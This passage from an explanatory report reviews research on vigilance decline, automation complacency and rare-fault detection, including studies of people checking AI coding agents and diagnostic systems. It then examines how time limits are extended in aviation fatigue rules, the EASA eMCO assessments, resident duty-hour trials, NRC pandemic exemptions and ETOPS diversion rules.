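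Other researchers objected that Thomson's team had ignored large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree. They think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss entirely, but accept that some measured losses are artefacts, including some caused by lapses, when a person stops responding. The evidence is therefore stronger for the stricter criterion than for sensitivity loss, so some "missed" faults may be ones the operator half noticed but did not report.

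### Depleted attention or boredom

*Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) describes the dominant explanation as "resource theory", the idea that watching uses up a limited supply of attention. The theory fits the finding that people do worse when harmless background events come faster, even when each event is equally likely to be a signal. They also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, which prevent short rests.

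A rival explanation is underload, in which the job gives people too little to do and their minds wander. Mackworth's telephone message is good evidence for something like this, since one sentence probably could not refill a depleted supply of attention. People may also adjust to how rare the signals are. Practice sessions often contain many signals, so people begin the real task expecting too many and report fewer as they learn the true rate. According to Klein and Feltmate, an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation.

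They also mention that jumping spiders respond less over time in a similar test, and that caffeine reduces the decline, so human boredom may not account for all of it. Like Broadbent before them, they expect no single explanation to cover every case. This makes monitoring jobs harder to design, because depletion suggests giving the operator less to do, while underload suggests giving them more.

### Do laboratory results carry over to real work?

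Some of the sharpest doubts about the evidence for this decline come from researchers in the field. Teichner thought researchers had assumed the decline more than they had established it. He found no study that fully met his standards, and relaxed them because otherwise he would have had almost no data. Participants typically had little practice. He also suspected that they lost interest from one session to the next, though he based this only on his own reactions as a participant. Klein and Feltmate write more mildly that many experiments have "a degree of unreality", because researchers redesigned the task to suit their theories.

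Experiments with bored volunteers probably overstate the decline, since professionals have more reason to keep trying. But Mackworth's participants were shown 36 signals an hour, while a professional may wait months for a serious fault, so the experiments probably also overstate how well people monitor at work. The decline is unlikely to be produced only by laboratory conditions, because the RAF had this problem with its observers before the experiments. The percentages measured in Mackworth's clock test are much harder to apply to a control room.

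### Complacency about automation

People in a vigilance experiment look directly for a signal, while people supervising automation look for cases it has missed and may check less because it usually works. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that this automation complacency harms performance. In the experiment, 40 people ran a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while the computer monitored the engine gauges and corrected most malfunctions.

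*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults tried to catch malfunctions that a computer missed. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the computer caught 14 at high reliability and 9 at low. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at catching its failures. People with the variable system soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions left to them. With constant reliability, the detection rate stayed low and only partly recovered when the automation failed completely for the last 20 minutes.

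Whether the constant system caught 14 malfunctions or 9 made no significant difference. People seem to have relaxed because the automation was consistent, even when it performed poorly. But each of these subgroups had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

In the 1993 experiments, people whose only task was to monitor the gauges caught failures very efficiently. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) similarly found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. A manager who extends an automated run so that the operator can do other work creates this condition.

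Seven or even two failures every ten minutes is far more than most real systems produce. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also cause problems when automation that is 99% to 100% reliable fails completely. But the highest reliability they tested was 87.5%, so their results cannot show how closely people watch a system that almost never fails.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

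People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, and according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7% when the target was present half the time to 30% when it was present 1% of the time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that this can happen partly because people get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly.

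*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that even professionals, such as radiologists and airport security officers, show the effect. It also reports that drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards become rare. Targets can also be much rarer in real work than in the laboratory. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rate of targets well below 1% for both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

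People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which weakens a common argument for cutting supervision, that light monitoring is enough once faults are rare. On Wolfe's figures, people would miss 350 targets in 10,000 images when half the images contain one, and 30 when 1% do. Making targets 50 times rarer cuts misses only about 12-fold. The system is still safer overall, but a risk assessment that keeps the old miss rate will overstate the improvement.

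A second monitor may help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who see the same low rate of targets can make the same mistakes. If two monitors each miss 30% of faults independently, 9% of faults get past both. If they tend to miss the same ones, the figure could be close to 30%.

### People supervising AI systems

Recent experiments on AI mostly measure how many errors people catch, and few measure how this changes over hours. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made a mistake that the automatic checks caught in two, and made a mistake that the checks missed in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

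Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent mistakes in the first round of three tasks and 51.4% in the second. They may have improved because they saw their first-round results in between. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Of the silent mistakes that participants failed to fix, 79% came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Better programmers caught more mistakes, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

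The results after a visible failure are more relevant to long runs. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, people become more careful after a failure, but a single correct task is enough to undo that.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians used an AI diagnostic system whose reliability declined over four blocks of cases. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned the decline unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when asked directly about changes. Tiredness is not a good explanation, because half of the physicians gave their own diagnosis before seeing the system's, and the accuracy of those diagnoses did not fall. Trust in the system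 fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on the study's scale, so some physicians may have sensed a problem without being able to name it.

People also struggle to catch errors in finished AI text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

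One experiment found that accuracy fell on one of two tasks as people reviewed more items. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether news items were fake and whether an AI had written them. Their accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% in the first ten responses to 60.9% in responses 21 to 30, while accuracy at spotting AI writing stayed at about 56%. The researchers call this result exploratory because they pooled the responses and did not account for people who dropped out.

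### What a longer watch does to missed faults

Suppose a system develops a dangerous fault once per 1,000 hours on average. The expected number of faults in a two-hour run is 0.002, and an operator who misses 10% of them misses 0.0002 per run, or one in every 5,000 runs. In an eight-hour run, the expected number of faults is 0.008. If the operator now misses 30% of them, that is 0.0024 missed faults per run, or about one in every 420 runs. Making the run four times as long therefore increases the expected number of missed faults twelvefold.

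The miss rates are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on how they change during the run.

| Share of faults the operator misses | Two-hour run | Eight-hour run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% throughout | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 4 |
| 10% over a two-hour run, 30% over an eight-hour run | 0.0002 | 0.0024 | 12 |
| 10% in the first half-hour, 20% after that | 0.00035 | 0.00155 | 4.4 |

The last row is closest to the laboratory curve, which drops early and then flattens. On that curve, risk grows only slightly more than in proportion to the length of the run, because the operator was already missing 20% for most of the two-hour run. Risk would grow by close to a factor of twelve only if the operator kept getting worse for hours, perhaps through tiredness or because the longer run comes with other work. An assessor should therefore look for evidence on the later hours before using a figure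 like 30%. The assessor should also check whether the 10% came from a real watch or from a short test with a fresh operator, since a short test could understate the risk of the existing limit.

### What helps

Breaks are the best-supported way to reduce the decline. Besides Mackworth's result, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced it. Recovery is not always complete, however. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, people watched for three ten-minute blocks, took a break, and then did a fourth block. Their sensitivity in the fourth block was still lower than in the first.

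The case for rotating operators is mostly inferred from the evidence on breaks. If a fresh operator takes over every two hours and each misses 10% of faults, the eight-hour run in the example leaves 0.0008 missed faults, a third of the figure for one tired operator. But faults are just as rare with rotation, and a new operator who is also used to the system working may be just as complacent. Operators can also lose information at each handover.

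Inserted test signals, such as the weapon images that airport scanners can add to real bags, are meant to make targets less rare, but the evidence on them is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better at catching cancers than having two people read each scan.

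Test signals may be more useful for measurement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an AI agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. It also suggests tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. A company could use planted errors to replace the 30% in the example with a figure for its own staff, although people who expect tests may watch more carefully than usual.

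Telling people how they are doing also seems to help. In an 18-minute test in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it. In real work, feedback needs test signals too, because operators can't be given feedback about faults that nobody noticed.

Alertness detection is the least convincing of these remedies for people who supervise AI. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, but someone can look at a screen without checking what is on it. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements with smart glasses and heart and breathing measures with a watch. Eye movements did not reliably show whether a person would catch a silent mistake, and the heart and breathing measures did not differ between mistakes caught and missed. Time was a better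 guide, since people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the mistake and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. When they caught the mistake, they also spent more of that time not typing, so software that treats an idle keyboard as inattention could flag the most careful reviewers.

Designers can also make faults easier to notice. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, louder, brighter or longer signals improve detection and make it steadier over time. Dissanayake's participants readily found the mistakes that made the checks fail. Such signals help only with faults that the system can recognise. In the 1992 flight simulation, the green "OK" light stayed on whenever the automation missed a malfunction.

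## How are time limits for human crews and staff extended?

People monitor less well the longer they work, so most safety-critical industries cap working hours. Aviation regulators do this for airline pilots in two ways, the older of which is a table of fixed limits. In the European Union, a pilot who starts in the morning and makes one or two flights may be on flight duty for at most 13 hours, or 11 if the duty starts in the evening. Extra flights lower these limits.

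A fixed limit is easy to check and leaves little room for dispute. It is also crude, because the same 13 hours apply to a pilot who slept well at home and one who slept badly in an airport hotel. Under the European rules, the captain can normally add up to two hours when something unforeseen happens on the day. The airline must report any overrun of more than an hour to the regulator.

The newer way to extend time limits is a fatigue risk management system, in which an airline measures how tired its crews are and adjusts their work to match. US rules let an airline exceed the fixed limits if the FAA approves such a system. The airline has to show that the system protects against fatigue-related accidents and incidents at least as well as the limits do.

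### What an airline has to show

Suppose an airline wants to schedule a 14-hour duty on a route where the limit is 13. It first identifies the hazards, which are anything that could make this duty more tiring than those its crews already fly. The pilots might land at 4 a.m. by their body clocks, or the hotel at the destination might be noisy. Airlines often use a mathematical model of sleep and the body clock to predict how alert the crew will be at each stage.

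Then the airline collects data. Pilots wear a wrist motion sensor that estimates their sleep, rate their own sleepiness, and take a short reaction test during the flight. The UK CAA (2019), Britain's aviation regulator, included all three measures in an evaluation of ways to assess pilot fatigue. The airline can compare the results with those of crews on a duty that is already legal. If pilots are no sleepier before landing on the 14-hour duty than on a 13-hour one, perhaps because it leaves at a better time of day, the airline has a reasonable case for the longer duty. If they are sleepier, it can add a pilot or change the departure time, and measure again.

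The regulator reviews the evidence and approves the duty with conditions. The airline must then keep checking crew fatigue reports and comparing planned with actual hours, because a duty that looked acceptable in the spring may run late all summer.

The comparison shows only that the new duty is about as tiring as the old limit allowed, not that the old limit was safe. The monitoring also depends on pilots admitting that they are tired. According to *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a 2025 paper by the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), few airlines worldwide have adopted these systems, and poor safety culture discourages reporting in many regions.

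### The proposal to leave one pilot alone

On long flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that crew members can take turns sleeping while two stay at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", or eMCO, in which a crew of only two would take turns flying alone during the cruise while the other slept. In 2022 the planemakers' international association was urging the UN's aviation body to plan for such flights (Fortune, 2022), and Airbus was studying whether two pilots could safely replace three.

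European pilots can already fly alone while a colleague naps, a practice called controlled rest. The nap may last 45 minutes, and the pilot then needs 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking control. A review on the website of EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, found general support for controlled rest as a remedy for unexpected fatigue, but only one highly relevant study and little discussion of how impaired pilots are when they wake.

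The eMCO segments would last 120 to 150 minutes, about three times as long as a controlled rest. The proposal would therefore extend the time a pilot spends alone and make it routine rather than exceptional. EASA commissioned a study from a team led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, with its German counterpart DLR, on whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. The team published its conclusions in June 2025.

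### Going through the flight scenario by scenario

In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) first set out how an ordinary crew of two handles each event that can occur in flight, grouped under four tasks: coordinating the flight, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its path and dealing with contingencies. They then went through about 25 scenarios again with one pilot asleep, to work out what the second pilot had been contributing. This is close to the partial re-assessment that US nuclear plants carry out for licence renewal, except that the team looked for reliance on two pilots rather than on a 40-year period.

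Some scenarios barely changed, because a planned change of course needs only one pilot and the cabin crew handle most passenger disturbances. Others, such as a loss of cabin pressure, changed a great deal. At 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness after the cabin loses pressure. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time, and the researchers could not say whether this was feasible.

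The most serious case is a lone pilot who collapses or falls asleep. In an older simulator experiment, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice a subtle incapacitation. The team found no instrument that could match a colleague at noticing this. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that is much slower, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

How often this would matter is uncertain. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion report on flying with one pilot throughout, cites a survey in which European pilots reported noticing a colleague subtly incapacitated about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would happen in about one in every 200 segments of two and a half hours. But the survey did not define "subtle", the answers probably include ordinary tiredness, and pilots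 who had seen such a case may have been more likely to respond.

The same report draws a starker comparison from US accident data for the 1980s. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 recorded incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines recorded 51 incapacitations, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The charter aircraft were presumably smaller and less automated than a modern airliner, so the comparison overstates the danger of eMCO, but it does show the safety value of a second pilot.

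Cross-checking was the most widespread problem, because many of the procedures assume that one pilot catches the other's slips. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the team found no way to replace the second pilot for all of them. Toilet breaks were another obstacle, since healthy pilots go about every two hours and the lone pilot can't leave the seat.

### The A320 test: sleep, boredom and an engine fire

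*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of the team's two simulator experiments, which used an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig. Sleep inertia is the grogginess after waking, which can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. The researchers wanted ten crews to fly twice each, but after ten months of recruiting they had five crews, which flew once each.

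The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. At 6:30 the first officer put on a sleep mask and the captain flew alone. Two crews completed the planned 150-minute rest, and an engine caught fire 40 minutes later. For the other three, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. The engine caught fire three minutes after the announcement.

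| Average time from the fire warning | Planned end (2 crews) | Rest cut short (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Warning cleared | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

This result favours the proposal. Crews with a newly woken pilot were practically as fast at the urgent steps. They cleared the warning later, mostly because one crew took 11 minutes, but that step isn't time-critical. However, one of the three woken pilots did not consider himself fit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work.

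The times are also a weak test of sleep inertia. Where the team had sleep recordings, the pilots had been woken from light sleep and had been awake for nearly four minutes when the fire started. Sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more than speed, but the team measured mainly speed. One captain deliberately slowed down to give his colleague time to wake, and the times alone don't show whether a crew was slow by choice. With five crews, the researchers did no significance tests.

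The lone captains may have been the bigger concern. Four of the five reported high fatigue during the segment, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. In the two full-length segments, both captains agreed with the statement "I feel bored". But they had started short of sleep, and the rules of the experiment barred them from using coffee or snacks to stay awake. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fatigue came from being alone. The first officers rested reasonably well, sleeping for 99 of the 130 minutes available in the full-length segments.

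### The A350 test: decisions made alone

In the second experiment, nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The pilot in command rested while the other pilot flew. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports two scenarios, one in which a passenger became gradually more ill and one with a double hydraulic failure. The resting pilots waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar and did not sleep, so the experiment tested the effect of being away from the cockpit but not of grogginess after sleep.

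Most of the lone pilots could manage the illness, which had a median rating of 3 out of 10 for mental demand. The median for the hydraulic failure was 7.9, and two pilots gave it the maximum of 10. All nine still carried out the failure checklists correctly, which is the best evidence in the study that one pilot with good automation can cope. Several pilots said the failure would have been much harder to handle in an older aircraft.

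The pilots made mistakes that a colleague usually catches. One chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that crosswinds had closed the airport. He realized this only when he explained his decision to the returning pilot. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure, and found out because a second alarm sounded.

One of the mitigations also failed. The procedure barred the returning pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, to let sleep inertia wear off. Five of the nine pilots broke this rule in the medical scenario, and six did in the hydraulic scenario. They found it artificial to sit and watch during an emergency, especially as the person responsible for the flight. These pilots had some excuse because they hadn't been asleep, but a risk assessment for an extension would probably be wrong to assume that pilots will wait the 15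 minutes.

The lone pilot also had to decide when to wake the resting pilot. In the medical scenario, four pilots called their colleague early and five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Pilots said they would be reluctant to wake a captain unnecessarily. They also saw a risk in using the rest periods to justify longer duty limits. If a flight can legally reach its destination only because both pilots rest on the way, ending a rest early may mean landing somewhere else, and the lone pilot will hesitate even longer.

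### The verdict on eMCO, and what has happened since

The team concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA adopted this finding, using the current cockpit as the reference. It listed incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checks and physiological needs as the main concerns.

This is a weaker claim than saying eMCO is unsafe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were developing to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. The manufacturers argue that automation already handles most of the cruise, and that regular sleep would leave both pilots fresher for the landing. EASA accepts that newer technology has made aircraft systems more resilient and supports pilots better. If drowsiness monitors and automatic cross-checks are shown to work, much of the 2025 assessment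 will need repeating.

Opponents think the idea is mainly about money. The three federations argue that it solves no existing safety problem, though their members' jobs are also at stake. In *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, the aviation doctors Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) also object that the second pilot is one of the main protections against risk. The savings are less obvious than either side suggests. Assuming that regulators would not lengthen duty limits for eMCO, Rutten, Zon and Roelen expected equipment and training costs but no economic benefit.

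EASA had already moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, as *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported that January. It now wants the new "smart cockpit" technology proven in ordinary two-pilot flying first. That seems sensible, because a drowsiness monitor can be compared with what the second pilot notices while that pilot is still there to step in.

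In May 2026 EASA went further in the other direction and again recommended two people in the cockpit at all times. It had made the same recommendation after a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015, but relaxed it in 2016 and let airlines decide for themselves after a risk evaluation. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (EASA, 2026) restores the recommendation, citing cases that include a Lufthansa incident in 2024. The second person can be a trained member of the cabin crew, and an airline can be excused only if it shows equivalent safety in a documented risk assessment. The recommendation isn't binding, and EASA has not abandoned automation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving toward specific requirements for AI systems.

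### Longer shifts for hospital doctors

Medicine, unlike aviation, has tested longer hours in large randomised trials. In the United States, newly qualified doctors train for several years as "residents", and the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) limits their hours. In 2011 it capped shifts for first-year residents at 16 hours. Many surgeons objected that residents were now leaving during operations and handing over their patients to colleagues who did not know them.

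In the FIRST trial (Bilimoria et al., 2016), researchers randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes to follow either standard or flexible rules for a year. Programmes under the flexible rules could ignore the limits on shift length and time off between shifts, but had to keep the average week to 80 hours. The trial covered about 139,000 patients. Within 30 days, 9.1% of those treated under the flexible rules died or had a serious complication, compared with 9.0% of those treated under the standard rules.

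iCOMPARE used a similar design in 63 internal-medicine programmes. Silber and colleagues reported in 2019 that 30-day mortality went from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. Both trials set out to show that flexible rules were "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. In iCOMPARE the margin was one percentage point, and the upper confidence limit for the difference was 0.93 points. The flexible programmes passed, but the result doesn't rule out nearly one extra death per 100 patients. The best estimate was 0.4 points worse, which could easily be chance.

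These trials compared rules, but the residents' sleep differed little under them. Basner and colleagues tracked about 400 first-year residents in iCOMPARE. Those in flexible programmes slept an average of 6.85 hours a day, and the others 7.03. A difference of about ten minutes is unlikely to change mortality much. The trials are good evidence that hospitals could safely have more freedom within an 80-hour week, but much weaker evidence that a doctor in the 24th hour of a shift is as safe as one in the tenth.

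The ROSTERS trial tested long shifts more directly. Six children's intensive care units each used a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and a schedule with no shift over 16 hours, in random order. Contrary to their expectations, Landrigan and colleagues reported in 2020 that residents made more serious errors on the schedule with shorter shifts (97.1 per 1,000 patient-days) than on the one with longer shifts (79.0).

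### Why workload and handovers blur the result

The units in ROSTERS had not hired enough doctors to fill the shorter schedule. Each resident looked after 8.8 patients on average, compared with 6.7 on the long shifts. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per resident, the shorter schedule was no longer associated with more errors. On the shorter schedule, errors rose in three units, fell in one and stayed about the same in two.

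An earlier trial supports this explanation. In 2004 Landrigan and colleagues compared long and short shifts in one hospital's intensive care units, using four first-year residents instead of the previous three to cover the shorter schedule. Residents made 36% more serious errors on the long shifts. Taken together, the two trials most likely mean that shorter shifts help when a hospital pays for the extra staff and can do harm when it doesn't. But the adjustment in ROSTERS is weaker evidence than the randomisation, since units with fewer patients per doctor may have been better run in other ways.

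Short shifts also require more handovers, where information is lost. Covering a day with 12-hour shifts takes two handovers instead of one. In FIRST, 46% of residents under the standard rules reported handing over a patient with an active problem, compared with 32% under the flexible rules. Better handovers can prevent some of this loss. When Starmer and colleagues trained residents at nine hospitals to use a structured handover, medical errors fell by 23%. The A320 crews similarly found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest.

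The ACGME extended its limit before most of this evidence was published. From July 2017 it let first-year residents work 24 hours in a row, plus up to four more for handovers and teaching, and kept the 80-hour week. Only one of the three trials, FIRST, had published results by then, and it covered only surgery. The iCOMPARE safety results, published in 2019, broadly supported the decision. ROSTERS showed in 2020 that shift length cannot be judged separately from staffing. None of the trials' main results included harm to the residents themselves, although Barger and colleagues had found in 2005 that first-year residents had more than twice the odds of a car crash after a very long shift.

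### A shortened review: nuclear plants in the pandemic

In March 2020, US nuclear plants risked having many of their operators ill or in quarantine at once. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, limits certain plant staff, including control-room operators, to 16 hours of work in any 24-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days, and also sets rules on days off. There was no time to collect fatigue data, so on 28 March the NRC told plants how to get a quick exemption from these limits.

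It set the replacement limits in advance. A plant had to tell the NRC that it could no longer meet the normal rules and commit to the following:

- no more than 16 hours of work in any 24, and 86 in any seven days
- at least ten hours off between shifts
- no more than 14 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts
- at least six days off in any 30
- continued observation of staff for signs of fatigue, and a way for them to declare themselves unfit

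An exemption lasted up to 60 days, and a plant that needed longer had to apply again.

The weekly maximum rose by 19%, but average weekly hours over a longer period could rise by more. Someone working 12-hour shifts with six days off in 30 averages about 67 hours a week. One of the normal rules that the exemption could replace limits the average to 54 hours a week over six weeks.

Unlike the airline process, this review did not require plants to measure how tired their operators were or show that the new hours were as safe as the old ones. The NRC relied on general knowledge about fatigue, kept the limits on a single day's work, and accepted some extra risk because short-staffed plants would also have been a risk. It kept supervision in place while extending the hours, whereas eMCO would loosen both the hour limits and supervision. The expiry date made the thin evidence easier to accept,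 because if 86-hour weeks turned out to be a mistake, a plant could continue them for at most 60 days before it had to ask the NRC again.

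## How did twin-engine airliners earn longer diversion times?

The FAA took decades to loosen its limit on how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport, whereas the NRC loosened its working-hour limits within days, on little new evidence. If one engine fails over the ocean, the crew has to divert to a usable airport on the remaining engine. US rules therefore keep twins within 60 minutes' flying time of such an airport, calculated for one engine in still air, unless the FAA approves a longer diversion time. Airlines call flights beyond that limit ETOPS, which first stood for "extended-range operation with two-engine airplanes" and now means "extended operations".

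### From 60 minutes to 180 and beyond

The restriction is older than jet airliners. According to FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), in 1936 airlines flying aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along the route. Regulators introduced the 60-minute limit for aircraft with two or three engines in 1953 and exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964. The rule that combined the later steps gives their dates (FAA, 2007).

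| Year | Diversion limit for twins | How the FAA allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 minutes, in the Caribbean | Individual exceptions |
| 1985 | 120 minutes, or 138 case by case | Advisory circular |
| 1988 | 180 minutes (138 withdrawn) | Revised circular |
| 1994 | 138 minutes again | Policy letter |
| 2000 | 207 minutes, in the North Pacific | Policy letter |
| 2007 | 240 minutes and more, in certain regions | Regulation |

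An advisory circular is guidance on how to get the FAA's permission, and the policy letters added to that guidance.

Most of these steps look modest individually, but by 2000 they had more than tripled the limit. Small steps like these misled the Challenger engineers, but the FAA had some protection because from the end of 1988 it tied longer limits to a measured rate of engine failure. Before then it had no such number and used a method that FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) calls "fix all problems". The agency investigated the causes of engine trouble on each type of aircraft and made the repairs a condition of approval.

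### What the aircraft and the airline have to show

The FAA approves the aircraft and the airline separately. For the aircraft, the traditional route starts with a record in ordinary service. Under Appendix K of the airworthiness rules, FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the world fleet with the same combination of airframe and engine must have logged at least 250,000 engine-hours, although the FAA can accept fewer if other evidence compensates. A twin logs two engine-hours for every hour it runs, and short flights over land count too.

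The manufacturer then calculates the in-flight shutdown rate, the number of engine shutdowns in the air per 1,000 engine-hours over the past 12 months. The maximum acceptable rate is lower for longer diversion time limits.

| Approval sought | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 |

A manufacturer whose engine shutdown rate is between 0.02 and 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours can get approval for 120-minute diversions only with a list of corrections that would bring the rate down to 0.02. Over 250,000 engine-hours, a rate of 0.05 would produce about 12 shutdowns, a rate of 0.02 about five, and a rate of 0.01 two or three. The FAA therefore usually has some real failures to study, and relies less on what a failure-free record can prove. A document listing the required parts, corrections and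 maintenance procedures defines the approved configuration.

Under the 1988 circular, an airline also needed its own operating record. It normally had to fly the aircraft for 12 months before it could use a 120-minute limit, and then for another 12 months at 120 minutes before it could move to 180. It also had to train its crews and dispatchers, set up a stricter maintenance programme and make at least one validation flight. Approving the airline separately makes sense because poor maintenance can cause an engine to fail even if that model has an excellent worldwide record.

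Some equipment works for only a limited time, regardless of the engines. The main example is the system that suppresses fires in the cargo hold. It has to last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes, in case the aircraft has to wait or make a second approach, so a 180-minute limit needs 195 minutes of protection. Manufacturers also have to consider the crew's workload and physical needs over the longest diversion. Checking for these limits resembles searching the robot's assessment file for every "four hours". Under the international rules adopted in 2012, a national regulator may let an airline exceed the time limit of such a system only if a specific risk assessment shows equivalent safety, according to SKYbrary's *Extended Range Operations*.

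### The chance of losing both engines

The shutdown rate has to fall as the limit rises because, after one engine stops, the other may have to run alone for longer. On an eight-hour flight, two engines run for 16 engine-hours. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance that one stops is 16 × 0.00005, or 0.0008. If the other then has to run for two hours, the chance that it also stops is 2 × 0.00005, or 0.0001. The chance that both stop is therefore 0.0008 × 0.0001, or about 8 in 100 million flights.

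| Diversion time | Shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Both engines stop, per 100 million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.05 | 8 |
| 3 hours | 0.05 | 12 |
| 3 hours | 0.02 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 0.01 | 0.6 |

If the FAA had allowed three hours at the old rate, the estimate would have risen by half. A rate of about 0.04 would have been enough to cancel that increase. The FAA instead required 0.02, which cut the estimate to about a quarter of its two-hour value. Lowering the shutdown rate has a large effect because the rate enters the calculation twice, once for each engine, while the diversion time enters only once.

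In a Defense Daily article, the statistician Pierre Sprey calculated the same figure for three hours, 1.92 in 100 million. The article gives this as a rate per hour of engine operation, but the calculation actually produces a rate per eight-hour flight. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it assumes the aircraft is always at its maximum distance from an airport.

In 2003 the FAA proposed a fuller model, in which the risk is proportional to the product of the route's length, the average distance to a diversion airport and the square of the shutdown rate. Halving the rate from 0.02 to 0.01 would allow four times the average diversion distance at the same risk. A working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions compared several such formulas. It concluded that at a rate of 0.01, the risk of independent engine failures no longer justified a limit on diversion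 time.

The 2007 rule therefore uses a rate of 0.01 for aircraft approvals beyond 180 minutes, so the FAA does not have to re-evaluate the engines at each further extension. The aircraft's most time-limited system sets the maximum instead. The 0.02 rate still applies to the 207-minute allowance in the North Pacific, which needs only a 180-minute aircraft approval. European regulators preferred a sliding scale, from 0.014 for three hours to 0.01 for ten. Their approach keeps the link between the limit and the evidence, but the FAA's is simpler and applies the strictest rate from the start. In its 2008 circular, the FAA still tells airlines to plan for 180 minutes or less where possible, so it does not treat extra distance from an airport as harmless.

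### What breaks the independence assumption

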